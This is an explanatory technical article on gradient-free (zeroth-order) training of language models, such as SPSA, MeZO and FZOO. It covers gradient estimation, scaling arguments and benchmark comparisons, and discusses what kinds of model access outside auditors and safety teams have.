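# Gradient-free training of AI models and what it means for oversight and auditing

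## Why a trainer or auditor may have no gradients

Gradient-free training, also called zeroth-order optimisation, is a family of methods for changing an AI model by running it, scoring its outputs and adjusting the model according to the scores. Nearly all large models learn through backpropagation instead, which calculates how each number inside the model contributed to an error. Backpropagation requires full access to the model's internals, which some people who want to train or audit a model do not have.

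Suppose a safety team wants to fine-tune a company's model to find out whether a little extra training brings back behaviour that the company had trained away. The company will not hand over the model, but it offers an interface where the team submits a text with the answer it wants and gets back a single number for how badly the model predicted that answer. The team can use this number to train something, but how much it can train depends on what else a request may contain.

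### What training normally involves

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes the result on, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the intermediate results are activations. The loss scores the output. For language models, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so it is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

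The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training uses it to adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for a small step size. In a model with 30 billion weights, measuring these rates by nudging one weight at a time would take about 30 billion forward passes, whereas backpropagation computes them all in one sweep from the last layer back to the first.

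That sweep takes extra computation and memory. *TrainDeeploy* (2026), a paper on training small models on very small chips, gives the arithmetic. A layer computes Y = WX, where W is its weights and X is its input. In the backward sweep, the layer receives Δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and must compute WᵀΔ to pass to the previous layer and ΔXᵀ to update its own weights. So each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward sweep. The second of these also uses X, so the machine must either keep X in memory until the sweep reaches that layer or compute it again.

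Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that get a high reward more likely. GRPO, a common method of this kind, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then uses backpropagation to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage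 less likely, so GRPO is a gradient-based method even though its rewards may come from any source.

### Four reasons for missing gradients

*Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-free methods as naturally suited to cases where gradients are unavailable, unreliable or too demanding to compute. A trainer may be short of memory, have hardware or a number format meant only for running models, have an objective with no usable gradient, or not own the weights. Some of these obstacles are much harder to remove than others.

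The most familiar reason is memory. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, found that a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 could run a model of 30 billion weights but could fine-tune only one of 2.7 billion with Adam, a standard optimiser that also stores a history of past gradients. For a 13-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning took twelve times the memory of inference (running the model). Training only a small set of added weights still took six times as much, because those weights sit throughout the network and the activations around them have to stay in memory. The paper's gradient-free method, MeZO, needs no more memory than inference. The twelvefold figure doesn't include the savings from gradient checkpointing, which discards activations and recomputes them during the backward sweep. A trainer with more time or money can often get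 around the memory limit.

Hardware at first seems harder to get around. Phones and other small devices have chips designed only for inference. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a study of Apple's chip for running neural networks, finds no native operation for computing the gradient of a layer's weights. When Apple's own software fine-tunes a model on a device, the forward pass may run on that chip, but the backward pass runs on the graphics processor or the main processor.

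Low-precision number formats also make gradients harder to compute accurately. To save space, devices often store weights with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16 or 32, and this rounding harms gradients more than it harms a model's answers. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error in one model's gradient, measured against a 32-bit reference, was 9.3% with 16-bit weights, 18.8% with 8-bit weights and 98% with 4-bit weights. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training that rounds at every step has to substitute a nonzero slope before it can backpropagate. *QuZO* (2025) reports that a forward-only method, which doesn't need this substitute, did better than gradient training when both worked in low precision, although its experiments had yet to use real low-precision computing routines. *Evolution Strategies at the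 Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model from scratch using only integers.

But "inference-only" often describes the software that came with a chip more than what the chip can do. The Apple study shows how to assemble a backward pass out of forward operations. Zheng and colleagues did something similar on two Qualcomm phones. They reused the stored inference weights to compute the missing product, kept the most sensitive layers at 16 bits and ran the rest of the training on the phone's main processor. This raised one model's accuracy on a movie-tagging test from 31.79% to 58.96%. MeZO, with the same data and the same trainable weights, reached at most 37.86%, and the gap was just as wide on the two other models. They ran MeZO on a desktop graphics card, so a slow phone does not explain its lower score. These results give anyone able to do this engineering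 a strong reason to prefer gradients.

The third obstacle is that the objective itself may have no useful gradient. Accuracy counts right answers, and a tiny change to one weight usually flips none of them, so the slope is zero until an answer flips and the count jumps. Human ratings and the pass-or-fail results of testing a program have no formula to differentiate. Gradient-free training needs only the score. Malladi and colleagues used MeZO, a gradient-free method, to train a model directly on accuracy, and it reached 92.7% on a sentiment task, against 93.3% with the usual loss. On a task of sorting questions by type, training on accuracy reached 68.6%, up from 32% for the untrained model but well below the 94.3% reached with the usual loss. Where a smooth substitute for the real objective exists, it is usually better to train on that.

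Reinforcement learning also weakens this third reason. GRPO differentiates the probability that the model gave to each answer, not the reward, so it needs the weights and a backward pass but no formula for the score. However, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group is right, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) tackles the same kind of problem without calculating gradients, using one reward per response. So a trainer who has the model can choose either kind of method when the objective isn't differentiable.

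The safety team has no gradients, and no engineering on its side will change that. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case where companies sell the use of models such as GPT-3 and customers usually get no gradients. Its method leaves the model unchanged and tunes only a prompt placed in front of the input. A provider could in principle compute gradients and share them, but it has reasons not to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that gradients and activations make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and perhaps to recover parts of it.

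### Forms of access

Auditors describe an outsider's access to a system in terms mostly borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs, and white-box access as full use of the system, including its weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access is anything in between, but papers differ on what it covers, so readers of an audit report can learn little from the term alone. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count it as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but cannot see the model's internals.

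For training without gradients it is more useful to ask what goes into the interface and what comes out.

| Access | What the outsider sends | What comes back | What the outsider can train without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Prompts | Answers | A prompt, using the outsider's own scoring of the answers |
| Outputs with losses or token probabilities | Prompts, perhaps with a wanted answer | Answers and numbers | A prompt, with a much finer score |
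| Scoring of perturbed weights | A small change to make to the weights, plus test inputs | A loss or reward for the changed model | The weights themselves, which stay with the provider |
| Full weights (white-box) | Nothing: the outsider can use the model directly | Everything, including activations | Anything, and backpropagation is possible too |

The second row matters because a loss can improve long before any answer changes. But token probabilities can also reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers, which is one of the risks Charnock and colleagues list.

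Scoring of perturbed weights is less familiar. A perturbation here is a small random change to the weights. The outsider can specify one with a seed, a single number from which a random generator on the provider's machine reproduces exactly the same perturbation, so there is no need to send billions of numbers. The closest kind of access in the auditing literature is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. Scoring perturbations gives much narrower access, since the outsider receives only the scores.

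If the safety team can send only text, it can use the returned losses to search for a better prompt, but it can't change the model's weights. If it can also ask the provider to perturb the weights using a given random seed before computing the loss, one loss per request is enough to fine-tune the model, as long as the provider also applies the resulting updates.

Outside-the-box access, a term Casper and colleagues introduced, covers information about how the developer made and deployed the model: training data, source code, documentation, settings and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add logs to the list. This kind of access is separate from the levels in the table. An auditor may have the complete log of a training run without any access to the model, or have the weights without knowing how the developer produced them.

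### Lacking gradients and lacking weights

Gradient-free training of a model's weights requires write access to them, even when it is described as "forward-only" or "black-box". *Evolution Strategies at Scale* states that its fine-tuning requires only inference, which is true of the computation, but each inference run uses a slightly different copy of the model, and an interface that accepts only prompts cannot produce one. MeZO also needs write access because at every step it shifts all the trainable weights one way, then the other, then restores and updates them. Liu and colleagues distinguish this weight-level training, which took off with MeZO, from input-level uses, such as tuning a prompt through an interface, which dominated before 2023. Only the input-level uses work for a customer who can do nothing but query the model. By contrast, the owner of an inference-only phone chip has access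 to every weight but no easy way to compute a gradient.

An auditor can still use gradients to inspect a model that was trained without them. Gradient-free training produces a set of weights, as other training does, and an auditor who has those weights and enough memory can choose a loss and compute its gradient by backpropagation. The auditor's loss need not be the trainer's objective, so this also works for a model trained on human ratings. It is harder for a model that works purely in integers, because the auditor must approximate the gradient across the rounding.

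The auditor cannot recover gradients from the training run itself, because nobody computed any. If the trainer saved copies of the weights along the way, the auditor can work out what the gradient would have been at those points, but those gradients did not drive the updates. Computing any gradients also requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators of the leading companies' models rarely get. Brundage and colleagues classed most of these evaluators' access in January 2026 as equivalent to a query interface.

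How much can training achieve using only scores? How much of that training can an auditor see from outside, from its records or from the finished weights?

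## Estimating a gradient from loss values

A trainer who can only measure a model's loss can still estimate the gradient. The usual way is to move all the weights slightly in a random direction and measure the loss, then move the original weights the same distance in the opposite direction and measure it again. The difference between the two losses, divided by the distance between the two points, approximates the slope along that direction. One slope gives little information about the whole gradient, but averaging many random directions, each weighted by its slope, estimates it.

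### The two-sided estimate

The estimate is

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) · z

As before, θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The direction z is a list of d random numbers, one for each weight, and ε is a small positive number that sets how far the weights move. The fraction, called the projected gradient, is a single number that estimates how fast the loss rises along z. Multiplying it by z gives a list of d numbers that can replace the gradient in the usual update, θ ← θ − ηg.

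James Spall introduced this approach in 1987 and named it simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) because it perturbs every weight at once. Spall's version divided by each entry of z instead of multiplying, which makes no difference when every entry is +1 or −1. Recent methods, including MeZO, usually draw the entries from a normal distribution, so they have to multiply, because dividing by an entry close to zero would make the estimate extremely large.

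To see why the estimate works, expand the loss for small ε:

L(θ ± εz) ≈ L(θ) ± ε zᵀ∇L + (ε²/2) zᵀHz

The term zᵀ∇L is the sum of the products of matching entries in z and the gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Subtracting one expansion from the other cancels L(θ) and the curvature term, leaving 2ε zᵀ∇L. Dividing by 2ε and multiplying by z then gives g ≈ z zᵀ∇L.

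The estimate for weight i is then zᵢ² times the correct derivative, plus a term zᵢzⱼ ∂L/∂θⱼ for every other weight j. If the entries of z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, zᵢ² averages 1 and each zᵢzⱼ averages 0. The average estimate is therefore the gradient, and the terms from the other weights are noise.

A one-sided version compares L(θ + εz) with L(θ). It can reuse L(θ) for many directions, so n directions take n + 1 forward passes instead of 2n. However, the error from curvature no longer cancels. For the loss θ³ at θ = 1, the true slope is 3. With ε = 0.1, the one-sided estimate is 3.31 and the two-sided estimate is 3.01. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the order of the two-sided error as ε².

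### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and the loss L = θ₁² + 3θ₂². At the starting point (1, 1), the loss is 4 and the gradient, (2θ₁, 6θ₂), is (2, 6).

Suppose the random direction is (1, −1) and ε is 0.1. The loss is 3.64 at (1.1, 0.9) and 4.44 at (0.9, 1.1), so the projected gradient is (3.64 − 4.44)/0.2 = −4. Multiplying this by the direction gives the estimate (−4, 4). For the direction (1, 1), the losses are 4.84 and 3.24, so the projected gradient is 8 and the estimate is (8, 8). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, (2, 6), but their average equals it exactly.

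The first estimate has the wrong sign for θ₁. A step of size 0.1 using this estimate alone moves the weights to (1.4, 0.6), taking θ₁ further from its best value of 0. The loss still falls from 4 to 3.04, because the change in θ₂ lowers it more than the change in θ₁ raises it. If the finite-difference error is negligible, a small enough step against any such estimate cannot raise the loss, because the slope of the loss along z zᵀ∇L is (zᵀ∇L)², which is never negative.

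But the step has to be small. With the estimate (−4, 4), any step size above 0.25 raises the loss, whereas with the true gradient the step size can reach about 0.36 before the loss rises. This difference can be far larger in a model with billions of weights.

### Choosing the size of the perturbation

A large ε adds error from higher-order curvature, as in the θ³ example. If ε is small, the two losses are nearly equal, and rounding error can exceed the difference between them. With ε = 0.001 and a true slope of 1, they differ by only 0.002. Half-precision (16-bit) numbers just above 2 are about 0.002 apart, so the change would be barely detectable in losses of that size stored in half precision.

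Both losses must also come from the same examples. If the trainer used two different batches whose losses differed by 0.1, dividing by 2ε = 0.002 would add an error of 50 to a slope of 1.

When ε is nonzero and z is normally distributed, the average estimate is exactly the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of L(θ + εz) over random z. Accuracy has no useful slope of its own, but this method can still train on it because its average over many perturbed models changes gradually. Evolution strategies start from the same smoothed objective.

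Smoothing also makes training favour flatter solutions among those with equal loss, because the smoothed loss is approximately L(θ) + (ε²/2) tr(H), where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, adds up the curvature in all directions. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) proves that gradient-free training converges to such solutions, under conditions on the loss. In its experiments, the trace fell for a test function, simple classifiers and RoBERTa, a medium-sized language model for which the trace had to be estimated.

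### Why the cost grows with the number of weights

Each entry of the estimate contains one useful term and d − 1 unwanted ones, so a larger model gives a noisier estimate. *Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed directions, the estimate's squared length averages (d + 2) times that of the true gradient, apart from a small finite-difference error. The factor is d if every direction has squared length d, as in the worked example, where d = 2. The two estimates there have squared lengths of 32 and 128, which average 80, twice the true gradient's 40.

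Noise in the gradient estimate limits the step size η. A step lowers the loss in proportion to η, but overshooting can raise it in proportion to η² times the squared length of the estimate. Malladi and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the loss, the largest safe step for a model with d parameters, using n directions, is n/(d + n − 1) times the largest with the true gradient. With one direction, the largest safe step and the guaranteed progress per step are both 1/d of what they would be with the true gradient.

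Averaging reduces the noise. With n directions and m examples, Liu and colleagues give the variance as roughly d/(mn), using about mn evaluations of the loss. A model with ten times the weights therefore needs ten times the evaluations for an equally noisy estimate. Perturbing each of the d weights in turn gives a nearly exact gradient with about d evaluations.

When the total number of forward passes is fixed, sampling extra directions at each step may not be worthwhile. Malladi and colleagues found one direction per step the most efficient in brief tests. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) compared steps of two and six forward passes at the same total number of passes. When all the weights of OPT-1.3B were fine-tuned for sentiment classification, two-pass steps reached 92.8% accuracy and six-pass steps reached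 91.9%. With RoBERTa-large, the figures were 89.9% and 86.9%.

### Better directions and their cost

Changing the distribution of z improves the estimate very little if all directions are still treated alike. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Ma and Huang (2025) prove that directions of fixed length minimise the variance and normally distributed ones do not, but the difference between d and d + 2 is trivial with a billion weights. They also find a second kind of minimum-variance direction, which is more accurate where the gradient is large. Constructing one requires the gradient, so in practice they use an estimate of it.

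Larger gains have to come from searching fewer dimensions or favouring promising ones. Sparse methods perturb only some of the weights, so the variance depends on how many they perturb. The trainer must choose which weights to perturb, and a poor choice leaves useful ones untouched. Preconditioned methods must first estimate the curvature of the loss, then reshape the perturbation directions to fit it.

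Low-dimensional methods draw a short random vector u, with r entries, and use a matrix P to expand it into a full perturbation Pu. If the columns of P are perpendicular and have length 1, the average estimate is PPᵀ∇L, the part of the gradient in the chosen r-dimensional subspace. The noise depends on r instead of the parameter count d, but training cannot use the rest of the gradient until P changes. *ZO-Act* (2026) chooses its subspace from the model's activations. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rank-one version, the smallest, gave the best accuracy on both Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B. Higher ranks captured more of the useful directions but added enough noise to cancel the benefit.

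A trainer can also learn which directions to sample. Parfenov and colleagues start with random directions and gradually shift the centre of the sampling towards those that lowered the loss. Each step tests five candidate directions, picks the best and then measures the loss in the opposite direction. In the OPT-1.3B comparison, this raised accuracy from 92.8% to 93.5%, and from 85.4% to 91.6% when training only a small set of added weights. The paper also gives a convergence bound that does not contain d, but the bound assumes that the search starts roughly aligned with the true gradient, which a trainer without gradients cannot ensure.

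*Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how strongly to perturb each block of weights, such as one attention matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has only 291 such blocks. A small neural network for each block sets the scale, and for a 30-billion-weight model the networks together take up less than 2 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues trained them on one small dataset and reused them on six others. Across four models and seven datasets, the method reached a lower loss than all four rival gradient-free methods in 82.1% of cases, and its accuracy averaged 2.5% above MeZO's. Training the small networks requires backpropagation through the model, though only once. Someone with access to gradients, most plausibly the model's provider, would have to do it for everyone else.

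| Directions | Forward passes per step | What else they require |
|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 2 | Nothing |
| n random directions, averaged | 2n | Nothing |
| Each weight in turn, one-sided | d + 1 | Nothing |
| Sparse | 2 | A choice of weights to perturb |
| Preconditioned | 2, plus any used to estimate curvature | An estimate of the curvature |
| Low-dimensional | 2 | A subspace that contains enough of the gradient |
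| Learned centre (Parfenov and colleagues) | 6 | A stored vector with one entry per trained weight |
| Learned scale per block (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 | One round of training with backpropagation |

### The forward gradient as a baseline

A gradient-free method may fail because the task is too hard or because the gradient estimate is too poor. The forward gradient helps distinguish these causes. It also uses a random direction z, but computes the slope zᵀ∇L exactly, with no ε.

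Forward-mode differentiation tracks how each layer's output would change during a forward pass if the weights moved along a direction z. If a layer computes Y = WX and its weights move in the direction Z, then Y changes by ZX + WX′, where X′ is the change in X passed on from the previous layer. The resulting change in the loss is zᵀ∇L, and multiplying it by z gives the forward gradient.

There is no backward pass, so the machine can discard activations as it goes. Malladi and colleagues put memory use at slightly more than twice that of inference, because z must be stored. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) adds that the method depends on software support, that a naive implementation saves no memory, and that someone who can only query the model cannot use it.

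Liu and colleagues argue that every new gradient-free method should be compared with the forward gradient, but none of the ten recent papers they reviewed made this comparison. If a model learns a task with the forward gradient but not with the loss-based method, the task can be learned from slopes along random directions, and the problem lies in the loss-based method. If both fail, the comparison is less informative, because the forward gradient has the same noise from its random directions. Only ordinary backpropagation can then show whether the task was learnable at all.

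### The dispute over scale

Classical theory counts the evaluations a method needs to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. For a smooth loss, if ordinary gradient descent needs about T gradients, the two-point method needs about dT loss values, where d is the number of weights. Taken at face value, this rules out using the two-point method to train a model with billions of weights.

In the worst case, the multiplication by d is unavoidable. Earlier results had left open the possibility that a method could learn once which directions matter and then reuse them for the rest of training. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) rules this out by constructing losses with a long chain of hidden directions, where finding one gives no information about the next. Even a randomised method that adapts to every earlier loss value needs a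 number of new loss evaluations that grows with d at each stage.

The counterargument is that a pretrained model's loss is flat in almost all directions. Moving along a random direction z is harmful only if the loss curves in that direction. With step size η, the overshoot is about ½η²(zᵀ∇L)² zᵀHz, where H is the Hessian. For normally distributed z, its average depends on the trace of H and the curvature along the gradient, not on the number of parameters d. The effective rank is tr(H) divided by the largest curvature. If all directions curve equally, the effective rank equals d and the classical penalty returns. If almost all of them are flat, it is far smaller.

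In the worked example the curvatures are 2 and 6, so the effective rank is 8/6, or about 1.3. Adding a million weights that have no effect on the loss would make the gradient estimate far longer, because each new weight gets a random push. But the entries for θ₁ and θ₂ would stay the same, and so would the loss after each step, so training would be no slower.

Malladi and colleagues prove that if the effective rank near the current weights is at most r, the slowdown compared with gradient descent depends on r, not on d. Their evidence that r is small was indirect, because measuring r on a large language model took too much computation. They cited earlier studies in which most of the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its main directions) were near zero, and their own finding that training fewer weights did not make MeZO much faster.

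*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) provides a firmer theory and a measurement. It replaces d with E, a limit on the total upward curvature relative to the largest curvature allowed. A two-point method that accepts only steps that lower the loss needs about ET evaluations, and no randomised method can do better by more than a constant factor, as long as ET is no larger than d. So Xia and Yuan's result, which covers all smooth losses, is compatible with the effective-rank argument, which covers those with little total curvature.

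Peng and colleagues then estimated the local curvature of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, while fine-tuning it with MeZO. The upper confidence bound on the local equivalent of E stayed below 15,000, over 8,000 times smaller than the number of weights. This strongly supports the reply, although GPT-2 is very small by current standards and the theorem requires the bound to hold wherever the loss is below its starting value, not only at the points they measured. A 15,000-fold slowdown would still make training impractical. The slowdown in practice has been smaller than this upper bound, since Malladi and colleagues gave MeZO only 32 to 100 times as many steps as gradient fine-tuning.

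The saving in evaluations also depends on randomness. A deterministic method needs about d evaluations to find each useful direction, and a run whose seeds are fixed in advance counts as deterministic. Peng and colleagues built simple losses on which such a run never reached its target, while runs with fresh seeds reached it 17 to 20 times out of 20. Someone who knew the seeds beforehand could in principle design a dataset to defeat them, though ordinary datasets are not designed that way.

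Other experiments also suggest that the number of weights is the wrong measure of difficulty. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned several medium-sized language models and compared their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions that fine-tuning needs. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension took fewer iterations to match gradient training, sometimes despite having more weights.

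All this evidence concerns fine-tuning and may not carry over to training from scratch. *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026) found the Hessian's eigenvalues heavily concentrated at zero in an image classifier too, but notes that pretraining a language model may require high-rank updates. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) states that in deep learning, these methods either do worse than gradient-based methods or work only in particular settings such as fine-tuning.

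### The case that the methods are underexplored

Liu and colleagues take the more hopeful side and make six arguments:

1. The choice of random directions matters, because it controls the variance.
2. Researchers should judge any reduction in variance together with the extra evaluations it costs.
3. The forward gradient should be a standard baseline.
4. Searching a low-dimensional subspace is more promising than perturbing every weight independently.
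5. Forward-only training is easy to distribute, since machines can exchange a seed and a single number instead of a full gradient.
6. Tests should separate the strength of the method from the ease of the task.

Nine of the ten papers they reviewed addressed the first point, but only one fully addressed the second.

Liu and colleagues also answer three opposing views. The first is that the methods are already powerful enough. They reply that the best-known successes, such as finding inputs that fool an image classifier, involve far fewer dimensions than a model's weights, and that proofs of convergence ignore limits on time and memory. The second is that the methods can never scale. They agree that variance is an obstacle but attribute it to the habit of searching the full space of weights. The third is that progress depends mainly on better estimators. They reply that hardware use and fair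 testing matter as well.

The reply to the second view holds only if a small subspace contains most of the useful gradient, and the evidence for the sixth argument shows that this depends heavily on the task. That experiment fine-tuned Gemma2-2B with four gradient-free methods on three language tasks, with and without prompts that make each task resemble the text prediction the model learned in pretraining. Without the prompts, most of the methods lost substantial accuracy and their ranking changed. Gradient fine-tuning does not need these prompts. The effective-rank argument leads to the same expectation, because Malladi and colleagues assume that pretraining has already brought the model close to the task. Gradient-free fine-tuning is therefore more likely to succeed at drawing out something a model can nearly do than at teaching it something new.

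## Fine-tuning a language model with two forward passes per step

In 2023, Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which applies the decades-old two-sided estimate to a whole language model. They contributed a way to compute the estimate in the same amount of memory as inference, along with evidence that it could fine-tune models with billions of weights.

### One step of MeZO

The trainer chooses a perturbation size ε and a step size η. Each step then runs as follows:

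1. Pick a batch of training examples and a random seed.
2. Generate the direction z from the seed and add εz to the weights.
3. Run the model on the batch and record the loss, ℓ₊.
4. Generate z again from the same seed and subtract 2εz, which leaves the weights at θ − εz.
5. Run the model on the same batch and record the loss, ℓ₋.
6. Generate z a third time and add εz, which restores the original weights.
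7. Compute the projected gradient, (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/(2ε).
8. Generate z a fourth time and subtract η times the projected gradient times z.

The earlier example has two weights, the direction (1, −1) and ε = 0.1. The weights go from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), then to (0.9, 1.1) and back to (1, 1). The projected gradient is −4, so a step size of 0.01 moves the weights to (1.04, 0.96), and the loss falls from 4 to about 3.85.

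MeZO generates z four times instead of storing it because z has one entry per weight, so storing it would double the memory. A model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each would need another 60 gigabytes. Because the seed always reproduces the same z, MeZO can generate an entry, apply it to its weight and discard it. In practice it handles a whole weight matrix at a time for speed, so the extra memory is the size of the largest matrix. This is 0.86 gigabytes for OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion weights.

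MeZO also keeps no activations, because it has no backward pass. On the 30-billion-weight OPT model, it used 58 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one 80-gigabyte A100. Full fine-tuning with Adam used 633 gigabytes across eight A100s. The seeds and projected gradients are also enough to rebuild a run afterwards.

### The 2023 results and their baselines

The main test used OPT-13B and 1,000 training examples for each of 11 language tasks. Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to train either all the weights, LoRA adapters (pairs of small matrices added to a layer) or prefixes (a few trainable vectors placed ahead of the input in every layer). With the best of these three options for each task, MeZO beat full fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of the 11 tasks, using about a twelfth of the memory. When MeZO trained all the weights, it matched that standard on 6 tasks.

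However, the fine-tuning baseline was weak. Fine-tuning with Adam made the model less accurate on two of the seven tasks, COPA and ReCoRD. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports Adam results for the same model on nine of the tasks, after 20,000 steps instead of 625, and most are much higher.

| Task | Before training | MeZO, best of three | Adam, 2023 | Adam, Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
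| SST-2 (sentiment) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 59.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 80.9 |
| CB (the same, with three answers) | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 94.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 59.0 | 73.8 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 38.5 | 64.4 | 63.5 | – |
| WiC (word meanings in context) | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| MultiRC (checking answers about a text) | 46.9 | 63.7 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
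| COPA (causes and effects) | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 | 88.0 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news text) | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 | – |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 89.5 |
| DROP (the same, with some arithmetic) | 14.6 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 31.3 |

Against the newer figures, MeZO's results are comparable on only two of the nine tasks, COPA and DROP, so "comparable to fine-tuning" was too generous a description. MeZO still improved the model on every task, often by a great deal.

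For OPT-30B and OPT-66B, Malladi and colleagues compared MeZO only with the model before fine-tuning and with in-context learning, which puts worked examples in the prompt. MeZO usually did best. On sentiment classification, OPT-66B scored 93.6% with MeZO and 89.3% with in-context learning. But on RTE, its score fell from 67.2% to 66.4% after MeZO training, and an attempt to train all its weights on SQuAD failed with the settings the researchers tried.

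MeZO also depends on suitable prompts. For sentiment, the prompt adds "It was" and a gap after the review, and the model fills the gap with "great" or "terrible". In a short test on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class, MeZO reached 89.6% on sentiment with the prompt and 51.9% without it, which is close to guessing. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions into six types, accuracy fell from 66.7% with the prompt to 19.5% without it.

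Training directly on accuracy gave similarly uneven results. With 512 examples per class, RoBERTa-large reached 82.7% on SNLI, a three-way version of the RTE task, against 83.0% with the ordinary loss, and 48.9% against 53.2% on five-way sentiment. It again did badly on TREC, scoring 26 points lower than with the ordinary loss. Making the right answer more likely doesn't raise accuracy until that answer becomes the model's first choice. This probably hurts most on a task like TREC, where the untrained model was usually wrong.

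### Time and memory compared fairly

On OPT-13B, MeZO took 20,000 steps and Adam took 625. Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO still needed only half the GPU-hours to fine-tune a 30-billion-weight model, because each step was 7.74 times faster and used one GPU instead of eight. Their step times work out to about 33 hours on one GPU for MeZO and 8 hours on eight GPUs for Adam. At 13 billion weights, MeZO takes more GPU-hours than Adam, about 15 compared with about 9.5. The saving at 30 billion comes largely from avoiding communication between GPUs, so it depends on how many GPUs backpropagation needs.

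That number falls if the trainer uses gradient checkpointing, which the 2023 measurements left out. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that, in its most favourable case for MeZO, backpropagation takes about 24 times as much memory without checkpointing and 5 times as much with it. For larger models the ratio approaches 2, as expected when the weights and their gradients take up most of the memory. At that ratio, a trainer with a fixed amount of memory could fit a model about twice as large with MeZO as with backpropagation. On one A100 in 2023, the model that fit with MeZO was eleven times as large (30 billion weights against 2.7 billion).

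### Getting more from each step

Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of steps. *FZOO* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss at the current weights and at eight random perturbations whose entries are all +1 or −1. It averages the eight one-sided gradient estimates into g and updates the weights by θ ← θ − ηg/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the eight perturbed losses. Random perturbations change the loss more where it is steep, so σ is larger there and the steps are shorter than where the loss is flatter.

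FZOO needed on average a third as many forward passes as MeZO, and an eighteenth as many on RoBERTa-large. Its accuracy was about two percentage points higher than MeZO's on three models of 2.7 to 13 billion weights, and it was also more accurate on average on OPT-66B. The paper describes FZOO's speed as "Adam-scale", but this comparison counts forward passes rather than time, and treats one Adam step as four passes. An FZOO step uses nine passes and takes about three times as long as a MeZO step. On OPT-1.3B, an FZOO step took 1.66 seconds and an Adam step took 0.58. With 16 examples per class, RoBERTa-large averaged 71.4% over six tasks with FZOO, 67.4% with MeZO and about 73% with gradient fine-tuning.

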